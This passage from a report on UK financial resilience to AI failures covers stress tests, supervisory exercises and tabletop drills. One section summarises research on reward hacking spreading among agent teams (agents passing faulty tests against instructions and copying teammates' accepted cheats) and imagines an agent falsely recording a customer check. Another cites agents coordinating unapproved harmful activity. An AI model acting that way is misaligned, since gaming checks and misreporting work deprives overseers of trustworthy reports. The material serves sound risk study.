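The Bank of England's Breeden told Parliament in April 2026 that the Bank was working with foreign counterparts on ways to simulate trading agents, to find out when they herd and amplify market stress and whether giving them different objectives would help. In a speech that June, she warned that agents could amplify volatility if they react in unison (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). A Chinese-language report of the speech, 信報財經新聞's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤*,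 named the partners as the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank. They are also considering circuit breakers and kill switches, which would limit or halt trading if faulty models caused a crash.

The Bank doesn't appear to have published results yet. In November its Financial Policy Committee was still examining what could happen when agents at different institutions respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). When it does publish, designers should probably use the results to choose the conditions for a scenario, such as a common news source or a market with few buyers. The review *Agentic Trading* (2026) similarly treats such simulations as a way to generate hypotheses. A simulation of herding can show that a sell-off is possible, but the size of the sell-off depends on how the researchers built the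 simulated market.

### When agents copy one another

Agents working in teams can also spread misbehaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming task with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. Agents were instructed not to cheat by writing code specially to pass the test, and to report the problem if they couldn't finish.

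When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' work and whether an automated check had accepted or rejected it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Catching the cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one in the record cheated anyway. Early warnings worked better. After an honest agent warned its team, 20% cheated if the record had not marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% if it had.

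Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Warnings kept that share to 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

A bank could build a scenario around the same pattern. Suppose its agents handle held payments from start to finish and can read one another's closed cases. One agent records that it has checked with the customer when it hasn't, and the quality system accepts the case because the box is ticked. The scenario's designer has to decide how many agents can read that case, how quickly staff notice the error, and whether staff can warn the other agents before the system accepts more cases like it.

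The designer shouldn't use the 94% figure, though. All the tasks were programming problems, the experimenters planted the first cheat in most experiments, and about 80% of the agents used one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model. To get a figure it could use, a bank would have to test its own agents on its own work.

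It is also unclear how long the behaviour lasts. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, every agent followed the rule on the second problem. Restarting the agents with a clean record might therefore contain the cheating, but the experiments did not test whether deleting a known cheat stops it from spreading.

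The behaviour could spread between firms only if their agents could see one another's work, perhaps through a supplier's shared memory or a common code library. Tieman and Markou point to the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved. But those agents belonged to one company, OpenAI. If firms have no shared channel, a sector scenario should treat copying as a problem inside each firm. Ten banks that use the same model could still discover the same shortcut separately, which would be correlated error.

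### The data a sector test needs

The concentration figures described earlier show which suppliers are popular, but a sector test needs a record of which firms use which model version, for which service and with which fallback. This is what such a register might contain for five invented firms:

| Firm and service | Main model | Fallback | If model A disappears | If an update to A2 is faulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
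| Bank 1, held payments | A2 | B | Moves to B | Makes more errors |
| Bank 2, held payments | A1 (older version) | B | Moves to B | No effect |
| Bank 3, held payments | B | A2 | Loses its fallback while others crowd onto B | Its fallback becomes unreliable |
| Insurer 4, claims | A2, inside a supplier's product | A2, through a cloud company | Loses both | Makes more errors, with or without the fallback |
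| Insurer 5, marketing emails | A2 | None | No important service affected | No important service affected |

A survey would find that four of the five firms mainly use model A. The register shows that if A were lost, only one important service would be left without any model, but two banks would switch to model B and a third would have no backup. A faulty update would affect a different set of firms.

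The test also needs the volume of work behind each register entry, the spare capacity of each fallback, and a common set of cases on which firms can compare their models' errors. A single firm can't collect this information, and competitors may not want to share it, so a regulator or industry group would have to collect it. That body would also need to protect the register, because an attacker could use it to choose which model to target. Firms would have to update their entries whenever a model version or a fallback changes.

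## What have sector-wide exercises tested and found?

Since 2022, the Bank of England has tested how the UK financial sector would cope with corrupted payment data, disrupted settlement between institutions and, this year, the loss of a cloud company. None of the findings published so far is about the failure of an AI model, but several apply to such a failure.

The tests are voluntary, and the Bank invites firms based on how much they contribute to services that the whole economy needs. The tests are exploratory, so firms don't pass or fail, and the Bank publishes only general lessons.

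The Bank judges disruption against a tolerance for the whole system. In March 2021 its Financial Policy Committee (FPC) set the deadline for payments as the end of the day they are due, which can be stricter than a bank's own tolerance. Suppose the payments bank from earlier sections loses its model at midnight, and every held payment is due on the day the customer sends it. By the next midnight, 10,000 payments have arrived and staff have cleared 4,000, so 6,000 are late. None has waited 24 hours, so the bank is still within its own tolerance. If ten such banks lost the same model, 60,000 payments would be late after the first day, although no bank would have breached its own tolerance yet.

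### Corrupted data in retail payments (2022)

The 2022 test involved providers and users of a UK retail payments scheme, which carries everyday payments for households and businesses. *Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test* (Breeden and Mackinnon, 2023) describes a scenario in which an attacker, helped by a malicious insider, changed payee details at two firms at once to redirect payments. The firms confirmed the attack outside business hours. The test assumed the disruption had occurred and did not examine the firms' defences. The regulators invited smaller firms as well as systemic ones. Participants worked out their responses on paper and could adapt the attack to their own systems as long as it stayed equally severe.

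The most useful finding was that firms need ways to reduce the harm as well as restore the service. If a bank can't make a payment on time, it might extend the customer's overdraft or provide emergency cash. Breeden and Mackinnon urged firms to make sure they could do this for large numbers of people. They also suggested common rules for the sector, so that customers of different banks would not get confusingly different help.

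Firms could also send payments through another payment system, but only if that system has enough capacity. Breeden and Mackinnon told firms to consider the capacity of any fallback they intended to use.

Decision-making was also a problem. One firm's response can hurt others, and the people who coordinate the sector may not be able to agree quickly enough at night. The letter recommends playbooks that show firms how others are likely to act, and named people who can decide when a committee can't. It also suggests drafting public messages in advance.

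A firm needs a clean copy of the data to restart after this kind of attack. Payment systems may hold one because they keep their own records, so the letter asks them to prepare to supply it and asks firms to practise receiving it.

The test also led the FPC to change its tolerance to allow for cases in which rushing to pay by the end of the day would do more damage than paying late. The tolerance now also allows for cases in which a firm can't restore its service until a third party has recovered, which is roughly a bank's position when its AI provider fails. But the PRA still expects each firm to stay within its own tolerances when a supplier fails.

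### Disrupted wholesale services (2024)

Wholesale services move large payments and securities between banks, funds and other institutions. In the 2024 test, providers and users of these services modelled a suspected cyberattack that affected the settlement of transactions, according to the Bank of England's *Thematic findings 2024 cyber stress test*. Financial Institutions News' *BoE sets out thematic findings from 2024 Cyber Stress Test* lists three versions of the scenario: a suspected attack, a confirmed attack and a longer one. Participants supplied data and then discussed their responses in workshops. A&O Shearman's *PRA thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025) notes that they estimated the operational and financial effects, as well as the effect on confidence.

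The participants were good at modelling and responding to scenarios, but they did not fully understand the FPC's tolerance or how their own disruption could turn into a financial crisis. With this gap in understanding, a firm could handle an incident well by its own standards and still make decisions that harm others.

Disconnection is the clearest example. When an institution comes under attack, others may cut their electronic links to it to stop the attack from spreading. This can also stop payments that the institution is still able to make. Afterwards, the institution has to convince the others that its systems are safe. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, its summary of the series, stresses that firms need to understand exactly what disconnecting involves, so that they can keep the connections to payment and settlement systems that are safe enough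 to use. By 2023 the industry had worked on a framework for reconnecting after a quarantine.

The suspected attack version probably best resembles an AI failure, because firms have to decide whether to disconnect before they know what has happened. The insurer in an earlier section had the same problem.

Rerouting also looked less promising than in 2022. Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 cyber stress test* (2025) reports that wholesale payments may be too complex and bespoke to move elsewhere, so firms that rely on a disrupted service should look for other ways to limit the damage. If a firm can move only some of its payments, it has to choose which go first. The FCA confirmed that its principle of treating customers fairly has a role in these choices when a firm prioritises transactions to protect financial stability.

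### The loss of a cloud company (2026)

In July 2025 the FPC set new objectives for the series, which now covers services beyond payments and settlement. The series is now called the Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST). The Bank invites systemic firms in rotation and can bring in companies it doesn't regulate as observers and advisers.

The 2026 test began in April and runs throughout the year. It explores disruption at a cloud provider and other third parties, and the Bank will publish general findings in summer 2027. The scenario matches that of SIMEX26, a sector-wide simulation of disruption at a global cloud company. CMORG, the industry resilience group that also keeps the scenario library, ran it in October.

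The two exercises can complement each other because a simulation shows how firms and authorities respond as events unfold, while a stress test gives them time to estimate the effects on their customers and on one another. An earlier simulation involved 29 firms and market infrastructures, as well as the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury. According to Data Protection Report's *Bank of England cyber resilience exercise* (2019), it modelled a long outage at one of the world's most important banks, and a main aim was to test whether the sector's coordination arrangements worked. CMORG doesn't appear to have published findings from the October 2026 simulation.

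A real cloud failure happened in the same month. *Google Cloud outage causes disruption across UK banks* (King, 2026) reports that customers of Barclays, Bank of Scotland, HSBC, Lloyds and Revolut, among others, had problems during a Google Cloud outage on 20 October. *FCA chief says Britain is unready for cyber and hybrid attacks* (YAC News, 2026) attributes the outage to a power failure in Google's London region. The Bank can therefore compare the estimates firms make in the 2026 test with what happened to several of them. For example, if a bank predicted that it could switch cloud regions in an hour, its logs from 20 October may show whether it did.

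### Will the 2027 test include the failure of an AI supplier?

Judging by the plans so far, the next sector-wide exercises will probably not test the failure of an AI provider or model. The Bank confirmed in November 2026 that its 2027 test will include a scenario about frontier AI (the most capable models). Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) describes a test of sophisticated cyber incidents and the disruption they cause. In December 2026 the financial authorities are also due to hold their own exercise on how they would coordinate if several cybersecurity incidents involving frontier AI happened at once.

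The summary of the Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) likewise treats frontier AI mainly as a cyber and operational threat. It adds that common technologies and providers are making the financial system more interconnected, and that recent incidents show how hard it is to control AI agents. Those concerns could support a scenario in which a supplier fails, but the Bank has not clearly committed to one. Business Quarter's phrase for the 2027 test, "AI-related operational disruption", is broad enough to include a supplier failure.

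The Bank set out its thinking at more length in July. In that month's Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the FPC considered three ways in which AI's cyber abilities might develop:

- In the best case, defenders find and fix software weaknesses faster than attackers can exploit them.
- In a middle case, large firms cope, but an attack or a precautionary shutdown at a shared supplier disrupts many firms at once.
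- In the worst case, unfixed weaknesses pile up, and attackers exploit the same ones at several firms or suppliers.

All three start from attackers and defenders who use AI. But AI can also cause disruption without a successful attack, because firms have to install many more security fixes, and a rushed fix can break something. According to the July report, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 bugs in a single month, around 20 times its normal rate. If each fix had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an outage, a bank that installed 20 a month would have an outage about once every four years, and one that installed 400 a month would have nearly five a year. The 2027 test could easily include this, since the FPC expects more errors and disruption from patching in all its scenarios.

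Even in the best case, the FPC warns, relying on a handful of frontier AI companies to find and fix firms' weaknesses could become a concentration risk. Something close to this happened in June 2026, when the US government order took Claude Mythos 5 away from the partners who were using it for defence.

The Bank could therefore cover both risks by also assuming, in its planned scenario, that the firms' main AI provider becomes unavailable during the attack. Firms would then have to show that they could keep fixing weaknesses without the model that had been finding them.

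The Bank has good reasons to start with attacks. In its survey with the FCA, 88% of responding firms expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years. The Bank can also build on a decade of work on cyber resilience. But if a test covered only attacks, firms would learn little about what happens when their own AI fails.

### The dispute with the Treasury Committee

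In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the authorities of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI and called for AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for a market shock caused by AI. The Bank rejected the charge in its April reply. It was already working on AI scenarios for several kinds of cyber and operational test, building on the series that began in 2022.

The argument about speed reflects a disagreement over whether AI needs its own test. An advantage of the Bank's approach is that the participants, methods and system-wide tolerance already exist. Much of the test for losing an AI provider would also be the same as for losing any other supplier.

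A separate test would make more sense for faults that existing scenarios tend to leave out. A bad update from a provider involves no attack or outage, so it fits awkwardly into a series that grew out of cyber resilience. Still, the 2022 test shows that the Bank can test a scenario in which systems keep running but the data are wrong. A test of a faulty model could adapt that scenario by replacing the wrong payee details with wrong recommendations.

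The committee's worry about speed is more convincing. The 2026 test will take more than a year from launch to findings. At the same pace, findings from the 2027 test would arrive in 2028, more than two years after the committee asked for tests. OpenAI usually gives six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, so firms may have replaced the models they used in the test before they read the results. The Bank could publish early warnings during the test, or ask firms to repeat the most important calculations when they change models.

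The Bank may also examine AI in a different exercise, the system-wide exploratory scenario, which covers how banks, investors and other firms affect one another through financial markets. In October, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported that, according to Bloomberg's sources, turmoil caused by AI was one of several options for the next of these exercises. The Bank had not yet decided.

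The current exploratory scenario, on private markets, already includes a fall in the value of AI companies and a setback to AI's development, so it tests the effects on those companies' lenders and shareholders. It might reveal which AI suppliers could run out of money, but not how a bank would review payments if one of them did. Even a new scenario about trading agents that herd would answer only the committee's question about a market shock, not the operational one.

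### What other exercises add

The European Central Bank ran a larger test, in which 109 banks each faced a cyberattack that got past all their defences and badly affected the databases behind their core systems. It assessed 28 of them in more depth. Finextra's *ECB cyber security test reveals room for improvement* reports that the test was meant to show how well individual banks would respond and recover. Such a test gives a supervisor a broad view of the banks' recovery plans, but it doesn't show whether the plans conflict with one another.

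An exercise by the FCA and the Ministry of Defence found this sort of conflict. About 120 leaders from finance, government and defence took part in the FCA's *Defence, Security, and Resilience Lab*. They faced false satellite-navigation signals across a region, several damaged undersea cables and a cyberattack on a cable landing station. Nikhil Rathi, who runs the FCA, said on 1 December 2026 that many of the plans firms had designed on their own failed once the simulated attack began.

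Firms at the Lab understood their own weaknesses but were less confident about spotting those they shared with competitors, according to YAC News. They might not know how far they relied on the same cables, software or hardware suppliers. The FCA afterwards suggested that firms ask whether their backups would still work if others switched to them at the same time, and whether those backups had a single point of failure. Regulation Tomorrow notes that these questions are a starting point, not requirements.

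The Lab is the best available evidence for a concern that the previous section supported only with a calculation, in which ten banks planned to move to a second AI provider that had room for three. The Lab did not involve AI, and the public accounts don't give the number of plans that failed or the reasons. But it suggests that experienced firms do make incompatible plans, and that they may not notice until someone puts them in the same scenario.

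Rathi also criticised what he called an instinct to delay among firms that wanted more certainty about threats before spending more on defences. Firms might likewise put off preparing for a model's withdrawal because nobody can tell them how likely it is.

International exercises address another problem, the need for authorities in different countries to act together. The G7 Cyber Expert Group, co-chaired by the Bank of England and the US Treasury, finished a cross-border coordination exercise on 18 May 2026, according to the Bank of Canada's *G7 2026 Cross-Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026). Twenty-five days later, the US order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in every country. An exercise about a cyberattack can assume that all the governments want the disruption to end, but in June the US government had caused the disruption. A future exercise could test what the other authorities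 would ask Washington and what they would tell their banks in the meantime.

Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced on 16 October that the G7 plans to hold tabletop exercises on AI, though officials had set no date, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). The G7's communiqué that day concerned frontier AI's effect on cyber risks in finance and ways to prepare for them together, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *G7*. These exercises therefore also seem more likely to start with an attack than with a supplier's failure.

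### Which lessons carry over to AI suppliers?

Most of the findings apply to the loss of a provider. Fewer of them help with a faulty update, as this comparison suggests:

| Finding from the exercises | If an AI provider disappears | If a model update is faulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soften the harm as well as restoring the service | Carries over | Carries over once the firm knows whom it has harmed |
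| Check that the fallback has room for everyone | Carries over, since firms have few providers to choose from | Matters less if firms can return to the old version |
| Decide in advance who can act at night | Carries over | Carries over, but only after someone has noticed the fault |
| Plan how to disconnect and reconnect | Carries over in part | Carries over, but firms lack an agreed proof that a model is sound |
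| Keep clean data to restore from | Helps with half-finished cases | Helps to find the affected cases, but not to correct them |

Reducing harm to customers can conflict with how a firm measures disruption. When the insurer from an earlier section loses its model, staff can settle 1,000 of the 6,000 claims that arrive on the first day. Suppose they can approve an emergency payment in a quarter of the time it takes to settle a claim. If they spend the day on emergency payments, they can help 4,000 customers instead of 1,000, but they settle no claims, so the backlog at the end of the day is 6,000 instead of 5,000. With no fallback, the insurer then breaches its limit of 10,000 after about 2.1 days instead of 2.4. An insurer that judged itself only by the backlog might reject emergency payments, even though they would do its customers more good.

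Clean data is less useful after a model fault than after data tampering. If an attacker changes the payee on a payment, software can compare the altered record with a correct copy and restore the right one. A fraud recommendation has no such copy. The bank may have perfect records of the customer's transactions and still not know whether the payment was fraudulent, so somebody has to judge the case again. This is why the payments bank needed two weeks to recheck less than three days of decisions.

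Reconnecting to a model is harder than reconnecting to a bank for a similar reason. After a cyberattack, specialists can look for the attacker's software and confirm that they have removed it. A provider can confirm that it has fixed a bug, but this doesn't prove that the model now makes good decisions about a given bank's payments. Each firm would have to test the model on its own past cases. Firms could save time by agreeing on a common set of cases and a minimum score, though criminals would benefit if they found out which cases were in the set.

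The findings due in summer 2027 will help most with the first hours after a provider goes offline, when a bank has to find out what it has lost, tell customers and decide whether to switch. They should also help banks that get their models through a cloud company, because the same outage could take down both the model and the computers that run the fallback.

Cloud exercises will be less useful for testing what happens after a bank switches to another AI model. A bank that moves its payment software to another cloud region usually runs the same software there and expects the same answers, but a different AI model gives different answers even if the switch works perfectly. A bank can learn from a cloud exercise how quickly it could restart a service, but it also needs to know how many more mistakes the replacement model would make.

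Cloud scenarios also tend to assume that the supplier is trying to restore the service, as Google was on 20 October. If a government order or a contract dispute cuts off the service, the length of the outage depends more on lawyers and officials than on engineers.

One idea in the July *Financial Stability Report* could be adapted to such a loss. The Bank is considering whether firms should have a "stand-in facility" that delivers a minimum level of service for the most important systems. Banks might jointly pay for a simple fraud-review model that they can run without any outside provider. It would be less accurate than their usual models, but banks using it would not have to compete for a rival provider's spare capacity. But all the banks would make the same mistakes during an outage, and an attacker would know which model to study.

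AI companies could make future exercises more realistic by taking part. Only a provider knows how much spare capacity it has, which customers it would serve first and how long it would take to restore an old version. The Bank's rules for the series let it invite companies it doesn't regulate as observers and advisers, so it could ask an AI provider to join the 2027 test without waiting for the Treasury to designate one as a critical third party.

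## What does a tabletop exercise reveal, and what does it miss?

In a *tabletop exercise*, people talk through their response to a scripted incident without touching live systems. The exercise is good at exposing confusion over who does what, but much worse at showing whether a fallback would work.

### How a tabletop runs

The organisers of a tabletop exercise write a script and decide who will take part. Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2026), in *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education*, describe the usual sequence. A briefing explains each person's role and how participants can contact one another. A facilitator then hands out new information in stages. Each piece, called an *inject*, might be an email, an alert or a news story. The participants discuss each inject and decide what to do before the next one arrives. At the end they review their decisions and agree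 what to fix. Because the facilitator sets the pace, a group can work through weeks of an incident in a few hours.

The payments bank from earlier sections could run a tabletop in an afternoon. It would need the head of payments, the reviewers' manager, a technology lead, the person who manages AI suppliers, a lawyer, a press officer and someone to take notes. The bank receives 10,000 held payments a day, staff can clear 4,000 a day without the model, and no payment should wait more than 24 hours. The bank's backup plan is to switch to a second provider.

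| Time in the scenario | New information | What the group has to decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday, 9 am | The model's drafts stop. The provider's status page shows no fault. | Who is in charge, and how long to wait |
| Monday, 11 am | The provider announces that a government order has suspended the model, with no end date. About 500 payments are waiting. | Whether to switch, and who can approve it |
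| Monday, 3 pm | The second provider warns that it may ration requests. It won't know the bank's share until 9 am on Tuesday. | Whether to wait for an answer or call in extra reviewers now |
| Tuesday, 3 pm | The second provider has turned the bank away. 7,500 payments are waiting, the oldest for 18 hours. A newspaper asks about a family whose house purchase is about to collapse. | Which payments go first, and whether to release small ones unchecked |

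The third inject casts doubt on the fallback but doesn't rule it out. If the bank does nothing, it breaches its tolerance 40 hours into the outage, at 1 am on Wednesday. Suppose extra reviewers could raise the manual rate to 6,000 a day as soon as the bank calls them. Calling them on Monday afternoon would delay the breach to hour 57, but waiting until the provider answers on Tuesday morning would delay it only to hour 48.

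In May 2026, the United Nations International Computing Centre (UNICC) ran a similar exercise on AI for technology staff from UN bodies and other international organisations. According to UNICC (2026), participants split into technical and leadership groups and had to defend their decisions under pressure as it became harder to tell malicious activity from legitimate behaviour.

### What discussion brings out

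At the second inject, the facilitator could ask everyone to write down, before anyone speaks, who has the authority to switch models. The technology lead looks after the connection, the head of payments answers for the service, and the supplier manager holds the contract. If they write three different names, the bank has found a problem that would delay its response in a real outage. The facilitator can use the same method to ask who may switch off a faulty model.

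The last inject forces a conflict between priorities. The press officer may want to release the family's payment at once, the lawyer may worry about treating other customers unfairly, and the review manager may refuse to let anything through unchecked. All three positions are reasonable, so they should have this argument before an outage.

Two published after-action reports show that large organisations do have these problems. Both reports cover *functional exercises*, in which people respond in real time through simulated emails, news and phone calls, rather than pure tabletops. But a group can also find out that it lacks a phone number or a decision-maker just by talking.

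Canada held its exercise, Cy-Phy 23, over three days in October 2023. Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2025) call it a large-scale functional exercise. Around 150 organisations and more than 650 people took part, though only 32 organisations played victims of the simulated cyberattack. Public Safety Canada's *Cyber-Physical Capstone Exercise After-Action Report* says that IT teams and emergency managers struggled to align their priorities, and that teams were slow to share information, even within the same organisation. Participants also realised they needed named points of contact. Reevely (2024), in *Major federal cybersecurity exercise found big problems with teamwork, communication, preparedness*, adds that people didn't always know how to reach each other when their main channels failed, and needed backup copies of their contact lists.

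The Canadian report also criticises the "minimal interaction" between players. The exercise's design may partly explain this, because organisations wrote their own injects and couldn't see what others were simulating unless they had scripted a link between them, which only a few did.

The American exercise is closer to an AI supplier failure because its scenario involved cloud services. More than 2,200 people took part in April 2024, according to *Cyber Storm IX* (2024), a report by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Most participants had not examined their cloud service agreements in depth beforehand. Some had bought cloud services through resellers and had no direct contact at the cloud company. A bank whose AI comes inside another firm's product is in the same position. Other participants lost their main means of communication and had no backup on record.

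Many customers were also surprised by how little of their data and systems the cloud companies could see. A bank might likewise expect its AI provider to tell it which payments a faulty model got wrong, but the provider may have no way of knowing.

### What the conversation leaves out

Participants in a tabletop exercise can agree to move to a fallback provider without sending it any payments, so the discussion doesn't test whether the fallback works. The third inject in the bank's exercise challenges the assumption that it does, but only because the scriptwriter had already thought of the problem. Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, note that practising under realistic pressure has exposed errors that discussions missed. In the international health exercises described in *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, participants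 rated them lowest on identifying key gaps.

In a scripted exercise, staff also learn of faults from the facilitator that they would have to notice for themselves in a real incident. A facilitator who announces that the model got worse three weeks ago has skipped detection, the hardest part of handling a faulty update. Cyber Storm IX left more of the detection to the players, and by the end of three days some organisations still had not discovered that they had a cloud incident.

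A tabletop can partly reproduce a fault that nobody announces. The facilitator could hand out 20 ordinary-looking case files, two of them with bad recommendations, and say nothing about a fault until somebody asks. The platform that Vykopal and colleagues used can also help, by branching the story according to a team's choices and logging when the team reaches each stage. But people at an exercise know that something is about to go wrong, so they will probably look harder than they would on a normal workday.

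A tabletop exercise also doesn't measure capacity, and in a discussion a confident guess will sound much like a measured figure. Suppose the reviewers' manager guesses that they can clear 5,000 payments a day without the model. At that rate the bank would reach its limit at hour 48, so the group would conclude that it could only just survive a two-day outage. At the real rate, the bank would breach its limit at hour 40.

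The quality of the fallback's work is even harder to discuss, because participants have no examples of it to look at. A second model might let through twice as much fraud as the first, and the group could spend an hour deciding when to switch without ever discussing that possibility.

The manager's guess may also be out of date if the reviewers have lost practice at working without drafts. Tabletop participants are usually managers, so the people who would know this may be absent. The bank could invite two reviewers and ask them to bring a few old cases they have tried to judge unaided.

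Other firms' reactions are guesswork too. In the sketch, the scriptwriter chose to have the second provider turn the bank away, and could just as easily have given the bank all the capacity it wanted. Bringing in more organisations doesn't fix this by itself, as the limited contact between players at Cy-Phy 23 showed. It helps more if the supplier plays itself. At Cyber Storm IX, staff from cloud companies answered customers' questions during the simulation, although far fewer customers contacted them than the organisers had expected.

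Finally, exercises are often judged by what their participants say about them. After the pandemic tabletops described in *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic*, more than 85% of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that they were better prepared for a future emergency, which may have been true but had not been tested by an emergency. Public Safety Canada also relied largely on feedback, polls and questionnaires when it called Cy-Phy 23 an overall success.

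### Do exercises improve later performance?

There don't appear to be any controlled studies of tabletop exercises on AI failures. The closest evidence comes from cybersecurity, where it is limited, and from health emergencies, where it is somewhat better.

*Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024) reviews 14 papers on cybersecurity and IT exercises, selected from 140 screened. Most of the exercises followed a fixed sequence of events. Only three papers dealt with how to assess participants. Six evaluated the exercise itself, but none reported using a specific research method to do so. The group's later work covers 25 exercises with 743 trainees, most of them students. It reports better engagement and collaboration, based on questionnaires and the views of eight instructors, but does not track how the trainees perform in real incidents.

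Health researchers have more evidence to draw on. *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 studies published since 2016. Ten measured what participants thought of the exercise and ten measured what they learned, but only two measured later behaviour and three measured results for the organisation. The one randomised trial retested participants after a week. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) found similarly limited evidence. Ten of its 15 studies described a single exercise, and only six gave enough information to satisfy more than half of the quality checks.

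Skryabina and colleagues had a rare chance to study exercises that were followed by a real emergency. In March 2017, health workers in Manchester held two exercises on treating mass casualties. The first, Exercise Elsa, was a tabletop. Exercise Socrates, a week later, was operations-based, and ambulance crews and hospitals practised distributing and treating simulated patients in real time. Two months later, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena.

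The researchers surveyed 86 people who had responded to that attack or to two others in London that year. Of the 28 who had attended Socrates, 24 (86%) said it had made a difference to their response, compared with 5 of the 13 (38%) who had attended Elsa. Among those who had attended only one of the exercises, the figures were 19 of 20 for Socrates and 2 of 5 for Elsa. This suggests that practising the work helped more than discussing it, but the tabletop group is tiny, and Elsa was mainly for commanders, who had different jobs on the night.

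The comparison with people who had attended no exercise is less encouraging. Those who had attended one rated their own training higher, by about 0.7 standard deviations, but the groups did not differ significantly on any of the other 17 measures, including how well people thought they had performed. Skryabina and colleagues call their findings "strong objective evidence" that exercises improved the response, which seems too generous for a study based on volunteers' self-reports. However, the comparison could also hide a real benefit, because people who had not attended an exercise worked beside colleagues who had. Some interviewees also gave specific examples of benefits. One said that commanders would not have used a new plan for sending casualties to hospitals if Socrates hadn't given them confidence in it.

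Prashanth and colleagues count this study as evidence about tabletops, one of their two studies of later behaviour. But the scenario they list for it is the one from Socrates. Calling Socrates a tabletop is disputable, although it used the Emergo Train System, which *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)* groups with tabletop-style simulations. A bank that only holds discussions should not expect the benefits that Manchester's staff attributed to Socrates.

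Two studies compared tabletops directly with more active training. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Simulation versus Tabletop Exercises in Skill Development* (Rashed, Cherukuri and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 64 emergency doctors to an hour of either a tabletop or a simulation. The tabletop group's median score on a knowledge test was 71%, against 57% for the simulation group. Doctors' comfort with handling a disaster rose about 0.3 standard deviations more after the tabletop, but the difference was not statistically significant, and a study of this size would usually fail to detect one that small. A written test may also favour people who have just spent an hour talking over people who have spent it carrying out tasks.

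Chou, Lin and Chen (*Prehospital and Disaster Medicine*, 2026) compared a tabletop with a functional exercise about an explosion at a train station. Both made hospital staff more confident, and the effect lasted longer after the tabletop. Neither significantly changed what staff knew about disaster medicine. Staff became more familiar with the hospital's plan, but that gain had disappeared six months later. If bank staff forget as quickly, an annual tabletop leaves them unfamiliar with the bank's plan for half the year, and the bank may have changed models in the meantime.

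An exercise can measure performance instead of opinion. *Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies* describes four Swiss pharmacies that each ran two full-scale exercises, at least four months apart, while assessors scored their performance. Staff completed 69% of expected actions in the first exercise and 84% in the second, and the time they took to gather a crisis team fell from 23 minutes to 5. The study had only four pharmacies and no comparison group, so some of the gain may come from knowing what an exercise is like. But a bank could easily time the same thing in a tabletop by calling participants without warning and recording when the last one joins.

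The debrief at the end is probably the part of a tabletop exercise with the best evidence behind it. A meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found that well-run debriefs improve performance by about 20% to 25%, or roughly 0.67 standard deviations. That finding covers debriefs in general, in training and at work. A debrief after a tabletop can review less, because participants can discuss what they decided but not how well they would have carried it out.

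### Confidence without much testing

Exercises can raise confidence without adding knowledge, so confidence is a poor measure of readiness. In a survey of 150 UK banking executives published by the consultancy KPMG in July 2026, 93% believed they could keep operating through a large-scale AI disruption. Yet 47% had run only one scenario test for the failure of AI systems, and 26% had run none.

These percentages must overlap, so at least 66% of the executives were confident after one test or none, and at least 19% were confident after none. Many also seem to have thought the danger lay outside their own bank. Of the respondents, 57% said that the growing concentration of AI, cloud and data providers was becoming a systemic risk to UK financial services. At least half of all respondents therefore saw a risk to the system but still expected their own bank to keep operating.

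KPMG sells advice on risk and regulation, so it benefits when banks worry about this. The survey also measures what respondents believe, and they may be right even if they have tested little. Some banks may be able to stop using AI tomorrow without much harm, although 75% of respondents called it vital or very important to their core operations. The number of tests is also a crude measure, because one test that timed real reviewers would be more useful than five discussions in which everyone assumed the fallback worked.

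### Why hold one anyway?

A tabletop exercise lets a bank talk through failures it can't stage, such as a government banning its main model for 18 days, or what would happen to its contract if a provider went bankrupt. The discussion can be done in an afternoon, and a bad decision doesn't delay anyone's payment.

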